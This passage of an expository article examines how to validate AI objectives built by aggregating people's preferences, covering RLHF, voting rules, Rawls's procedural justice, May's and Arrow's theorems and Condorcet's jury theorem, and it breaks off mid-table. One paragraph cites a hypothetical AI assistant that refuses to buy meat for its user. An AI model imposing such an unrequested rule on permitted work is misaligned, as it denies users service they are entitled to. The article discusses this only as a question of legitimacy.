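# Procedural legitimacy versus correctness when validating aggregated AI values

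## The problem of checking an aggregate of people's values

In artificial intelligence, value aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one objective for a system to pursue. Developers face this task whenever a system acts for people who disagree, as a chatbot with millions of users does. Validation then means judging whether the combined objective is acceptable. Political philosophers have long distinguished between accepting a collective decision because it was reached fairly and accepting it because it is right, since a fair decision may still be wrong. Validation is harder still for AI systems because the people available to judge the result mostly hold the same preferences that went into it.

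### From many preferences to one reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. Engineers build a planner or train a model to maximize that score. For a chatbot, the outcome is a response, and the function gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$.

Hardly anyone could write down such a function for politeness or good judgement, so developers usually estimate it from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a statistical model to find scores that would explain their choices. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. If 60 people out of 100 prefer the first response, the fitted difference is about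 0.4. It would be the same if all 100 people were unsure and each had a 60% chance of picking the first response. Fitting a model to pooled choices therefore turns disagreement between people into a score without anyone deciding how much the 40 should count against the 60.

The people whose preferences count in this way are the system's stakeholders, meaning those whom it affects and whom its designers consult, directly or through data. They need a common objective because one system in a shared environment takes one action at a time, and that action affects them all. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) examines how to choose a single policy to serve everyone when each person has a separate reward function, and therefore a separate best policy (a plan of what to do in every situation). If the reward functions are simply added up, the result can depend on their scales,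 which people's choices cannot reveal. If all of one person's scores doubled, that person would still make the same choices, but the policy with the highest total could change.

Alamdari and colleagues turn instead to voting rules, which use only the order in which people rank the options. A voting rule is a kind of aggregation rule, which is a method for turning many people's preferences into a single result, called the aggregate. Under plurality, each person gives one point to their favourite option. Under the Borda count with $m$ options, each person gives $m-1$ points to their top choice, $m-2$ to the next, and so on down to zero for the last.

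### Checking with an answer key

Validation is easiest to understand where some fact determines whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several such domains, including formal proofs, code that must pass tests, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a winner. Weather forecasting is another, since anyone can compare a forecast with the actual weather.

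A recent case shows how strong such a check can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and was far too long for any human to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds, none of which depended on what the people involved hoped about the hypothesis. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis separately from the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, some from third parties and in different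 programming languages, had checked the logic.

Answer keys have limits too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many checks test only necessary conditions, so a failure is evidence that a solution is wrong, but a pass means only that the check found none of the faults it tests for. A program can pass every public test and break on an input nobody tried. A checker also verifies only the formal statement people give it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen still believes the code contains a solution.

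Whether a task has an answer key matters for AI in general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Checking an aggregate of people's values is mostly an open-ended task. Liu and colleagues note that automatic checkers do not directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) identify a deeper obstacle in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, which is that reasonable people disagree about what an AI system ought to do, whether there is any fact of the matter, and how one would find it out. If designers were certain of the right norms, they could justify a system by showing that it followed them. Without that certainty, designers face what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap, which they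 commonly try to fill by asking people.

### The circularity argument

The objection starts from a case in which designers show their aggregate to a validator, a person who decides whether it is acceptable, and the validator approves it.

1. Designers build the aggregate from stakeholders' preferences.
2. The validator accepts or rejects it according to the validator's own preferences.
3. Those preferences are the stakeholders' own, or closely resemble them.
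4. So acceptance shows that the aggregate agrees with the preferences that went into it. It does not show that the aggregate is correct.

The aggregate may still be correct, and a validator can still be useful, because designers can make mistakes when combining people's values and a validator may notice them. A check is circular only for errors in the preferences or assumptions it shares with the thing it tests.

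Mathematicians have faced a version of the same worry. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that having one computer check another's work sounds circular. The check is still useful for two reasons. Programmers have written the core of Lean's checker several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The checker also follows strict logical rules, whereas the AI model that helped find the proof is statistical. A judge can therefore be of the same broad kind as the author and still test the author's work, provided the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Human validators in Step 3 have trouble meeting this condition, since people who share a society's values probably share many of its errors.

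### How far a check stands from its input

Checks differ in how much they share with the aggregate. In the closest kind, designers compare the aggregate with the same choices they fitted it to. A mismatch points to a fitting error, such as a bug or a formula too simple to reproduce what people chose. A fidelity check like this tests whether the aggregate reproduces the preferences behind it, or those of similar people. Designers can make it stricter by holding some choices back and trying to predict them, but Liu and colleagues warn that predicting them well is not sufficient. A system that maximizes the fitted scores will seek out responses that were rare or absent in the data, where the scores may be badly wrong even if they were accurate on average.

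Designers can also ask the same people again to find inconsistencies. Someone who ranked A over B on Monday and B over A on Friday may have no firm preference for the aggregate to reflect. The wording of the question may also be responsible. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points to a considerable literature in which very small differences in wording change people's answers substantially. If the second round produces a different aggregate, the designers know that the first one was based on unstable answers.

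Asking new people from the same population can reveal sampling errors, such as an original group that was too small or consisted only of people who happened to be available. But if the whole population believes something false, the new people will believe it too.

A different population may reject an aggregate that everyone in the first population approved, and so draw attention to an assumption that nobody there had questioned. But the rejection can be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 participants' reactions to 21 language models. The participants came from 75 countries, and the dataset was created to study how preferences differ between users and cultures. If participants from two of those countries disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether one group made a mistake or the groups value different things.

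The check farthest from the input is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Suppose all of a clinic's patients want an AI assistant to recommend the higher of two doses because they believe it works faster. A trial that found no difference in speed would show that they were all mistaken, which polling them would not reveal.

Facts of this kind could catch some shared mistakes more easily than others. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what a system should do, not as the final standard, since a system can satisfy preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. Facts can expose an uninformed preference, and often a self-defeating one, whose holder wants something that the preferred option fails to deliver. Prejudice is harder to expose, because a person can know every relevant fact and still count some people for less than others.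 Calling that an error requires a moral standard, and the dispute is about whether any moral standard exists that does not depend on what people agree to.

### Nine stakeholders and three policies

A small example shows which errors a panel can and cannot catch. Nine stakeholders must choose one of three policies. Four rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A.

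| Aggregation rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Borda count (2, 1 and 0 points) | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

Plurality voting picks policy A, even though A would lose a two-way vote to either B or C by five votes to four. B would also beat C, seven to two, so it would win both of its two-way votes.

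The designers recruit a fresh panel of 900 people with the same mix of views (400, 300 and 200). Designers who had used plurality would ask each panellist for a favourite, and A would come first with 44 per cent. Designers who had used head-to-head contests would ask about pairs, and B would beat A with 56 per cent and C with 78 per cent. Each team could truthfully report that a new panel, a hundred times larger, had confirmed its result. But the teams disagree about which rule to use, and the panel's answers are not evidence for either rule.

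A large panel can reveal that a small sample was unrepresentative by chance. If the designers had picked their original nine people at random from a large population with these views, there would have been about a 37 per cent chance that most of the nine preferred A to B, even though most of the population prefers B. With 900 people drawn at random, the chance is below one in a thousand.

Adding up reward functions would not settle the matter either. If each person's scores are their Borda points, B wins by 12 to 8. If the scores of A's four supporters are then multiplied by three, A wins by 24 to 20, even though those supporters' preferences and choices stay the same.

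Suppose, finally, that all the stakeholders care most about preventing accidents, and that C would prevent the most. Then seven of the nine are wrong about which policy best serves their aim. None of the three rules selects C, and a panel with the same mistaken beliefs would keep confirming A or B, so only counting accidents would reveal the error.

### Two answers to the argument

One answer accepts the circle and denies that it does any harm, because validation can only mean that the procedure was fair. If no fact settles the choice between A and B, a panel can't choose wrongly, and the questions worth asking are whether everyone had a say and whether the designers kept to the rule they had announced. The philosopher John Rawls's notion of pure procedural justice is the classic form of this view. It aims at legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even if they think it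 wrong. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. A user who sees nothing wrong with meat and has no other practical way to shop could fairly ask what entitles anyone to impose the rule, and "you had a vote on it" is at least a possible reply. But the vote also needs a justification. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because any democratic procedure rests on normative assumptions, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. The nine stakeholders would face this problem immediately, because they need a rule to choose between A and B, and a vote on the rule would need a rule of its own.

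The rival answer is that the aggregate tracks a truth. Each person's preference is then a fallible reading of something real, and combining many readings cancels out some of the error, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows for majority votes under certain conditions. Alamdari and colleagues draw the same distinction in technical work. They combine preferences that simply differ, whereas an earlier paper by Noothigattu and colleagues treats each person's reward function as a noisy copy of one true function. If there is such a function, agreement among people who judge independently is evidence about it, and step 4 of the circularity argument is too quick. But this answer assumes that a truth exists, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts that led designers to consult the public.

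The choice between these answers affects even routine quality control. Developers often measure how much their human judges agree. Coyne considers this a reasonable test when the judges are all trying to identify the same fact, since convergence suggests that they are finding it. He thinks it is the wrong test when the judges are meant to represent a divided public, or to exercise authority on its behalf, because there is no reason to expect them to agree.

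## Rawls's three examples and the claim that a fair procedure is enough

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) explains pure procedural justice by comparing people dividing a cake, a court trying a defendant, and gamblers making a series of bets. The three cases differ in whether anyone can say what the right result is without knowing how people reached it.

### The cake, the trial and the bets

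Several people want to share a cake, and all of them think equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. The others will leave the smallest piece, so the cutter does best by making the pieces equal. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because people can state the standard for a fair result before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it if the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Someone who didn't see the cake being cut could still check the result by weighing the pieces. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

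Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. It too has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence guarantee that it will. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man. A perfect record of the proceedings would not reveal the mistake, though a DNA test years later might.

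The bets have no such standard. Suppose Ana and Ben start with £50 each, bet £10 at a time on a coin, and stop when Ana has £90 and Ben has £10. Rawls would call that distribution fair, or at least not unfair, and would say the same of any other the bets might have produced. He assumes that neither player could expect to gain on average, that both bet voluntarily, and that nobody cheated. The pure case therefore has three conditions: no independent criterion picks out the right result, the procedure is fair, and people actually carry it out.

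The last condition rules out distributions that fair bets could have produced but didn't. If Ana had taken £40 from Ben's pile while he slept, they would also have ended with £90 and £10. Rawls points out that almost any distribution could have come from fair bets, so if that possibility were enough to justify a distribution, almost any distribution would be justified.

### Validation as an audit

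If combining people's values is like the bets, an aggregate is right or wrong only because of how designers produced it. The validator's job is then to check whom the designers included, how much weight they gave each person, and whether they followed the rules they had announced. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies this view to systems that learn by repeatedly making one choice for several parties with different rewards. It proposes that designers ask whose preferences shaped the decision instead of which distribution of rewards is best. On this account, outcome measures are values that someone imposes from outside.

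For the nine stakeholders and their three policies, an auditor would check that all nine had a vote, that each vote counted once, and that the designers chose plurality before they saw the rankings. If all three are true, policy A is acceptable. The circularity argument mostly doesn't apply to this audit, because these facts don't depend on anyone's preferences. The auditor could catch a missing group, a double-counted vote or a late change of rule, but would have no reason to object that policy C prevents the most accidents unless the rules entitled voters to that information.

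Results can still be evidence of whether the procedure was fair. If Ana won twenty tosses in a row, Ben would be right to inspect the coin. Similarly, a reward function that gave no weight to anything rural stakeholders had asked for would be a reason to check the sample. But if nothing was wrong with the coin or the sample, a strict proceduralist would have to accept the result.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of outcomes and procedures from the legitimacy of a structure, which depends on who sets a system's objectives and who has a voice in its development. In its example, a hiring system recommends the same proportion of applicants from every group, yet applicants cannot correct its results and disabled people have no part in developing it. An auditor who checked only the vote count would miss this sort of exclusion. Somebody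 also decided that the nine stakeholders would choose among A, B and C, and if that set of options was unfair, counting the votes fairly would not correct it.

Much current practice would do badly in such an audit. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, notes that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned with whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to cover. But better sampling would be only a partial remedy if the first of Rawls's conditions fails. *Justice After Identity* says that a system trained to please a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, but not necessarily with justice. Alignment with the procedure differs from alignment with justice only if justice depends on something besides the raters' approval.

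### Rawls on majority rule

Rawls describes the political process as at best a case of imperfect procedural justice, like the criminal trial. The independent standard for judging laws comes from his two principles of justice, which protect equal basic liberties and limit social and economic inequality. Majorities can fall short of this standard through ignorance, poor judgement or self-interest. "There is nothing to the view, then, that what the majority wills is right," he writes. Citizens who lose a vote must normally obey the law, but they may still think it unjust.

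Rawls argues that people have a duty to obey even an unjust law, because no workable constitution would always decide in their favour and agreeing on an imperfect one is better than having none. The duty has limits: over time the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups, and nobody has to accept the loss of basic liberties. He considers the duty doubtful for minorities that have suffered injustice for many years. An auditor who checks one decision at a time could miss this kind of repeated injustice. If a system settled a thousand questions by majority vote and the same 40 per cent lost every time, each count could be correct and the minority would still have a serious complaint.

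Sometimes the principles of justice leave several options open. Rawls's example is the rate at which a society saves for later generations, where the principles exclude the extremes but do not set an exact rate. A law is then just if it lies within the permitted range and the legislature has enacted it as a just constitution authorizes. Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. It is not fully pure because the vote does not define the right answer. Opponents of the law may have a point, but they cannot prove it from the principles that citizens share.

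A validator who followed this model would first check an aggregate against the limits, then audit the procedure. Suppose policy A would make the system unusable for deaf people, while B and C differ only in how cautious the system is. The validator would reject A regardless of the vote, then accept whichever of B and C had won under the agreed rule. Only the first check needs a standard from outside the vote. Some of that standard may come from the voters' own commitments, since *Position* observes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms that failed on their own moral terms. If a public professes equality but votes to exclude deaf people, a validator can show that it has contradicted itself without appealing to outside values. This method doesn't work when the exclusion is consistent with the public's own values.

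In his later work Rawls distinguished more sharply between legitimate law and just law. According to *Legitimate, but unjust. Just, but illegitimate* (Langvatn, 2016), he treated legitimacy as a weaker requirement than justice. A decision is legitimate if people with the authority to make it followed recognized procedures, and if both the procedure and the result are sufficiently just. A legitimate law can therefore be unjust, though not grossly so, and a law with just effects can be illegitimate if whoever imposed it had no authority to do so. For example, a hospital's software supplier might write better rules for an AI assistant than patients and staff would have chosen, but patients could still reasonably question the supplier's authority to set them.

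Langvatn adds that legitimacy is less urgent where cooperation is voluntary. Rawls was writing about the modern state, which people cannot simply leave. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) says that citizens can rarely if ever expect unanimity there and so need some kind of majority or plurality vote. People can leave some AI systems but not others. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's values can usually close the account, but someone whose benefits claim goes through a government's AI system cannot opt out, so the government system's designers need a much better answer when asked whom they consulted.

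### Why not toss a coin?

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks votes have authority because they are fair. When people disagree about two options, nothing is fairer than tossing a coin. A coin toss would also be much cheaper than campaigns and debates, as Estlund (2009) remarks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, and it would save a developer the cost of surveying thousands of people. Yet few would feel bound by a law that parliament had chosen at random. If a vote has more authority than a coin toss, fairness cannot be the whole reason. Estlund doubts that any theorist has really defended the view that fairness alone gives votes their authority.

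The obvious reply is that a fair procedure must respond to what people think. The mathematician Kenneth May made the idea precise in 1952. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, where each voter supports one of them or abstains, and the rule must meet four conditions:

1. It gives a definite result, either a win or a tie, for every possible set of votes.
2. It ignores who cast which vote (anonymity).
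3. It treats the two options alike, so that if all voters switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
4. If an option is winning or tied, and some voters move towards it while none move away, it wins (positive responsiveness).

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. An example with nine voters shows why. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose four people vote for A, four vote for B and one abstains. If everyone switched sides, the totals would be the same, so neutrality requires a tie. If the ninth person now votes for B, positive responsiveness makes B the winner, and further votes for B cannot change that.

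Tossing a coin amounts to declaring a tie every time and letting the coin break it. This satisfies the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because the result would still be a tie if all nine people came to prefer B.

Estlund has considered procedures that respond to people a little more. In his Post-Deliberative Coin Flip, people discuss the question and then pick at random among all the options that still have some support. He sees nothing unfair in this, even though an option with one supporter has the same chance as an option with a thousand. Another possibility is to draw one citizen's name and let that person decide. Five of the nine stakeholders prefer B to A, so B would have a 56 per cent chance of winning, and each additional supporter would raise that chance. Responsiveness in this loose sense therefore does not single out majority rule. May excluded such lotteries by requiring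 a definite result.

By Estlund's argument, a developer who says that the discussion makes the difference, because it gives good reasons more influence than bad ones, has abandoned the purely procedural view. Calling one reason better than another invokes a standard that does not come from the procedure. Estlund thinks we want people's views to count because we expect them to be at least somewhat better than chance, and he bases his own theory of democratic authority on that expectation.

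### The case for an equal say

Some egalitarians value responsiveness for a different reason. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who must act together disagree about justice itself, so any test of the result will reflect one side's view of justice. Majority rule gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's view less. A coin flip also treats views equally, but only by giving them all zero weight. This explains what is wrong with the coin flip without assuming that voters are wise.

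Waldron is best known for opposing judicial review, in which courts strike down laws passed by an elected legislature. Hickey, in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, questions whether such sceptics are fair to accuse its defenders of putting justice before legitimacy in the belief that "judges know best". Waldron also argues that judges who disagree settle the matter by a majority vote among themselves, and this applies directly to AI. An ethics board that overruled a public vote on a chatbot's rules would probably do the same, so it would be replacing one vote with a smaller one rather than replacing a procedure with the truth.

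Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from people's interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. Everyone's judgement about the common good tends to favour the kind of life they know, so even a well-meaning ruler would neglect some people's interests. An equal vote is a form of equality that everyone can recognize even when they disagree about nearly everything else. Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None II* (2014), objects to decision-makers who have a higher standing than everyone else. A company that writes the rules for a system that millions of people depend on has power over them that they do not have over it, even if the rules are wise.

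These arguments give people good reasons to accept an aggregate they would not have chosen, but not all of them rule out deciding by coin flip. Waldron's demand for the greatest equal weight does, but Kolodny's objection to hierarchy does not by itself, because a coin flip puts nobody above anyone else. Estlund could still object. Suppose 70 per cent of a library's visitors would like its assistant to greet them in one language and 30 per cent in another. A vote seems better than a coin flip, but perhaps only because it pleases more people, which anyone could measure without knowing how the library had decided. To show that the vote matters in itself, the egalitarian has to say that the 70 per cent would have a complaint even if the coin landed their way, which is plausible for a law but much less so for a greeting.

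Waldron's position also differs from the pure case because it leaves open whether questions of justice have right answers. He claims that it makes little difference whether they do, because nobody can produce the answers in a form that opponents have to accept. If he is right, a validator may truthfully say that an aggregate is mistaken but has no authority to overrule it.

### Three options and several fair rules

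May's theorem covers only two options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had already published a much less encouraging theorem about three or more. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. He required that the group rank A over B if everyone does, that the group's order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two, and that there be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these requirements.

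Majority rule fails because the preferences it produces can form a cycle. If one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Rawls mentions this problem in a footnote, but he considers it a worse defect that majorities can violate liberty.

The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but it lets opinions about one option affect the order of two others. For the nine stakeholders, it placed A above C by 8 points to 7. Suppose two of the people who ranked B over C over A moved B down to second place. Nobody would have changed their mind about A and C, but C would now be ahead of A by 9 points to 8. Plurality has a similar problem, since A won only because two people voted for C who would otherwise have voted for B.

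Each of these rules has its own defence. Peyton Young derived the Borda count from one set of conditions in 1974, and Robert Goodin and Christian List showed in 2006 that a different set, similar to May's, leads to plurality when voters may name only one option. Arrow's result depends on using rankings alone, so adding up reward functions would avoid it, but the scales of those functions remain unknown. So designers cannot defend a result just by saying that their rule was fair.

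B has more in its favour in this example. The policies can be placed on a line from A, the most permissive, to C, the most cautious, with B in the middle. All nine rankings fit this line because nobody ranks B last. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that when preferences have this shape, majority preferences cannot form a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. Here the middle voter is the fifth of nine, who ranks B first. But designers cannot count on this pattern when policies differ in several ways, such as caution, cost and privacy.

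A proceduralist can also deny that a fair procedure needs a unique fair result. Fair bets can end in many different distributions, and whichever one results is fair. By the same reasoning, A is acceptable if the designers announced plurality, and B if they announced the Borda count. This reply seems sound, but it makes the choice of rule very important, because a designer who already knows the rankings can choose the winner by choosing the rule. An auditor should ask who picked the rule and when, and should recompute the result under other reasonable rules. If the rules all agree, the choice made no difference. If they disagree, as they do here, the designers can say that A won under the rule they announced, but not that A is what the stakeholders as a group want.

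### Who decides that the procedure is fair?

An auditor who checks that every vote counted equally is assuming that equal weights are fair, which no vote has established. This is Steingrüber and Baum's bootstrapping problem. Voting on the weights could lead to a regress, because that vote would need weights too.

Designers could try to end the regress by judging procedures by their results. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on how to choose metrics for AI impact assessments, considers a reading of Rawls on which the justice of a process depends partly on its outcomes. It notes that if good outcomes were all that made a process just, a separate idea of procedural justice would be superfluous and assessors could measure outcomes instead. Judging procedures by outcomes alone would bring back the independent criterion that pure procedural justice excludes.

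People who lose a vote often argue that the procedure was unfair because the outcome was unfair. In *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), Joshua Cohen imagines a religious minority who argue this way, on the grounds that a fair procedure is one that yields fair outcomes. Cohen is answering the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who thought that people with different moralities could agree on fair processes even where they could not agree on results. Cohen argues that if moral disagreement leaves room for a consensus on procedure, it also leaves room for one on substance. Disputes over AI give some support to his doubts about treating procedure as neutral ground. People who disagree about what an assistant should tell teenagers about abortion are likely to also disagree about whether teenagers should have a vote on it.

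Another idea is to appeal to what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Rawls does something like this when he tests a law by asking whether conscientious legislators, guided by the principles of justice, would favour it. But Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that this test is procedure-independent in the relevant sense. It does not depend on the procedure people actually used, so a real vote can fail it.

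Waldron, Christiano and Kolodny can stop the regress at the moral principle that people are one another's equals, but they must then admit that at least one moral standard does not come from a vote. This is consistent, because a proceduralist can hold that there are truths about how to decide but none about what to decide, just as gamblers can know that a loaded coin is unfair without having any opinion about who ought to win. In politics the two are harder to separate. A principle that everyone counts equally also rules out some results, such as a majority decision to take the vote away from a minority, and Christiano accepts that a majority loses its authority when it does this. A proceduralist who starts from equality is therefore likely to end up with something like Rawls's quasi-pure case.

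Rawls holds that a theory of justice is shown to be sound as much by its consequences as by its premises, so people may revise a procedure because its results seem wrong, or change their minds about a result because the procedure seems right. This ends the regress without a first principle that needs no support, but the reasoning becomes circular again when the people revising the procedure are the same stakeholders whose preferences produced the aggregate. They can find conflicts between their rules and their judgements, but they may miss a mistake that both contain. For example, if a building's owners all think it natural that tenants should have no say over its security cameras, their rules and judgements will agree, and nothing in the exercise will prompt them to ask the tenants.

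## Condorcet's jury and the claim that votes track a truth

People who share a mistake may never discover it by consulting one another, but they might still reach the truth by voting if each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This possibility is the main support for epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are valuable at least partly because they tend to find correct answers. The mathematical argument for it comes from a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

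### The theorem and its mirror image

Condorcet's theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. The usual example is a jury deciding whether a defendant committed a crime. The theorem has two premises:

1. Competence: every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and $p$ is greater than one half.
2. Independence: learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is.

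If the number of voters $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term gives the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough to be a majority. With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648, higher than any one voter's 0.6. Condorcet concluded that $P_n$ rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 as that number goes to infinity.

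The figures below for competences of 0.6 and 0.51 come from *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001). Those for 0.4 follow by symmetry, since a voter who is right 40 per cent of the time is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

| Competence | 1 voter | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 24.7% | 7.4% | 2.1% |

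The formula is symmetric between truth and error. If 101 panellists vote on whether an aggregate is correct, a majority for "yes" is strong evidence that it is when each panellist has a competence of 0.6, and equally strong evidence that it isn't when each has a competence of 0.4. When competence is only just above one half, adding voters improves accuracy slowly. At 0.51, the majority among 1,001 voters is right only 74 per cent of the time.

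The nine stakeholders all wanted to prevent accidents, but only two of them ranked policy C, the safest, above policy B. A person chosen at random from a population with the same mixture of beliefs would therefore have a competence of about 0.22 on that question, below the 0.5 threshold in Condorcet's theorem.

### Votes as judgements

The theorem applies only if votes are about something that can be correct. The philosopher Joshua Cohen set out what this involves in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), which gave the view its name. His conception has three elements:

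1. There is a standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good, that does not depend on current opinion or on the result of the vote.
2. A vote expresses a belief about which policy is correct by that standard. It does not express a personal preference.
3. People adjust their beliefs as they make a decision, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the right answer.

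Cohen was replying to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued from results like Arrow's that elections cannot reveal a popular will. According to Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Cohen allowed that Riker might be right about a general will defined purely by a procedure. But if votes are judgements about what the group ought to do, a voting rule's failures show only that the rule is unreliable, not that there is no right answer to find.

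The second element causes trouble for value aggregation because most of the data consists of preferences. Someone who picks the chatbot response she enjoys more has not said which response would be better for users in general. A different question might elicit that judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, compare asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union, which invites a preference, with asking whether membership is "better for the UK", which invites a judgement. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, and whether that question has a factual answer depends on one's view of ethics. Rewording a question can get people to report judgements, but it can't create a fact for those judgements to track.

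Sometimes a choice can be correct without any moral fact to make it so. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) gives the example of a group choosing between two day trips when everyone wants the cheaper one. Their shared aim makes one choice correct, and they can disagree only about prices. The stakeholders who all wanted fewer accidents were in the same position. Designers have a harder problem when stakeholders want different things, because then no shared aim determines a correct answer.

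### More than two options

With two options, proceduralists can recommend majority rule as fair, citing May's theorem, and epistemic democrats can recommend it as accurate, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. List and Goodin point out that this agreement ends with three or more options, and they extend the jury theorem to plurality voting over any number of options.

They assume that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If voters also choose independently, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. This holds even when a voter's chance of being correct is well below one half. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of picking the correct option and 35 and 25 per cent chances of picking the two wrong ones, the correct option wins outright 41 per cent of the time with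 11 voters, 69 per cent with 101 and 96.5 per cent with 1,001.

The result of a vote depends on how people's mistakes are distributed as well as how many they make, so a popular misconception can do more damage than widespread guessing. Suppose each voter has a 30 per cent chance of finding the best of five options. If the other 70 per cent is spread evenly over the four wrong options, each attracts 17.5 per cent and a large electorate will almost certainly choose correctly. If one wrong option instead attracts 35 per cent, it will almost certainly win.

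List and Goodin also compared plurality with other rules, including the Borda count and head-to-head contests, and found little difference in accuracy with more than about fifty voters. This seems to let designers avoid arguing over which rule is fair, but only if voters have the right kind of competence. In the panel of 900, policy A won under plurality and B won the head-to-head contests. Suppose each voter's probabilities match the panel's proportions. If B is correct, voters are more likely to favour A than B, so plurality fails List and Goodin's condition. If A is correct, voters have less than an even chance of ranking it above B, so head-to-head voting is unreliable. If C is correct, both rules fail. When two rules give different winners in a large panel, at least one is probably not tracking the truth, though the votes don't show which.

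### Why the two premises conflict

A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but their votes may still not be independent, because people who never meet may have seen the same evidence. Common causes like this usually make people right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several, including shared witness reports, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that impair everyone's judgement.

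Dietrich argues that no single meaning of "probability" justifies both of Condorcet's premises, independence and competence. One meaning is a voter's probability of being right about a particular question, such as the verdict in one trial, with the witnesses, jury discussion and even room temperature held fixed. The remaining differences between jurors are then private, such as who slept badly, so independence is plausible. But competence now depends on whether the evidence in this trial is misleading. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect someone else, most jurors will get it wrong. To rule this out, an observer would have to know whether the defendant was guilty, and then would not need the jury's verdict.

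Alternatively, a voter's probability of being right could refer to a question drawn at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials. Competence is then plausible, because most evidence is not misleading, but independence fails. Dietrich imagines learning that 99 of the first 100 voters were wrong. The likely explanation is misleading evidence, so the next voter will probably be wrong too. The usual defence of the theorem relies on the large class of questions to justify competence and on the single question to justify independence, but Dietrich argues that neither reading justifies both.

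Suppose voters have a competence of 0.7 on 90 per cent of questions and 0.3 on the remaining 10 per cent, where the evidence is misleading. Their average competence is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$. Applying Condorcet's formula to that average would greatly overestimate how often large groups are right.

| Voters | Formula applied to the average of 0.66 | Actual accuracy |
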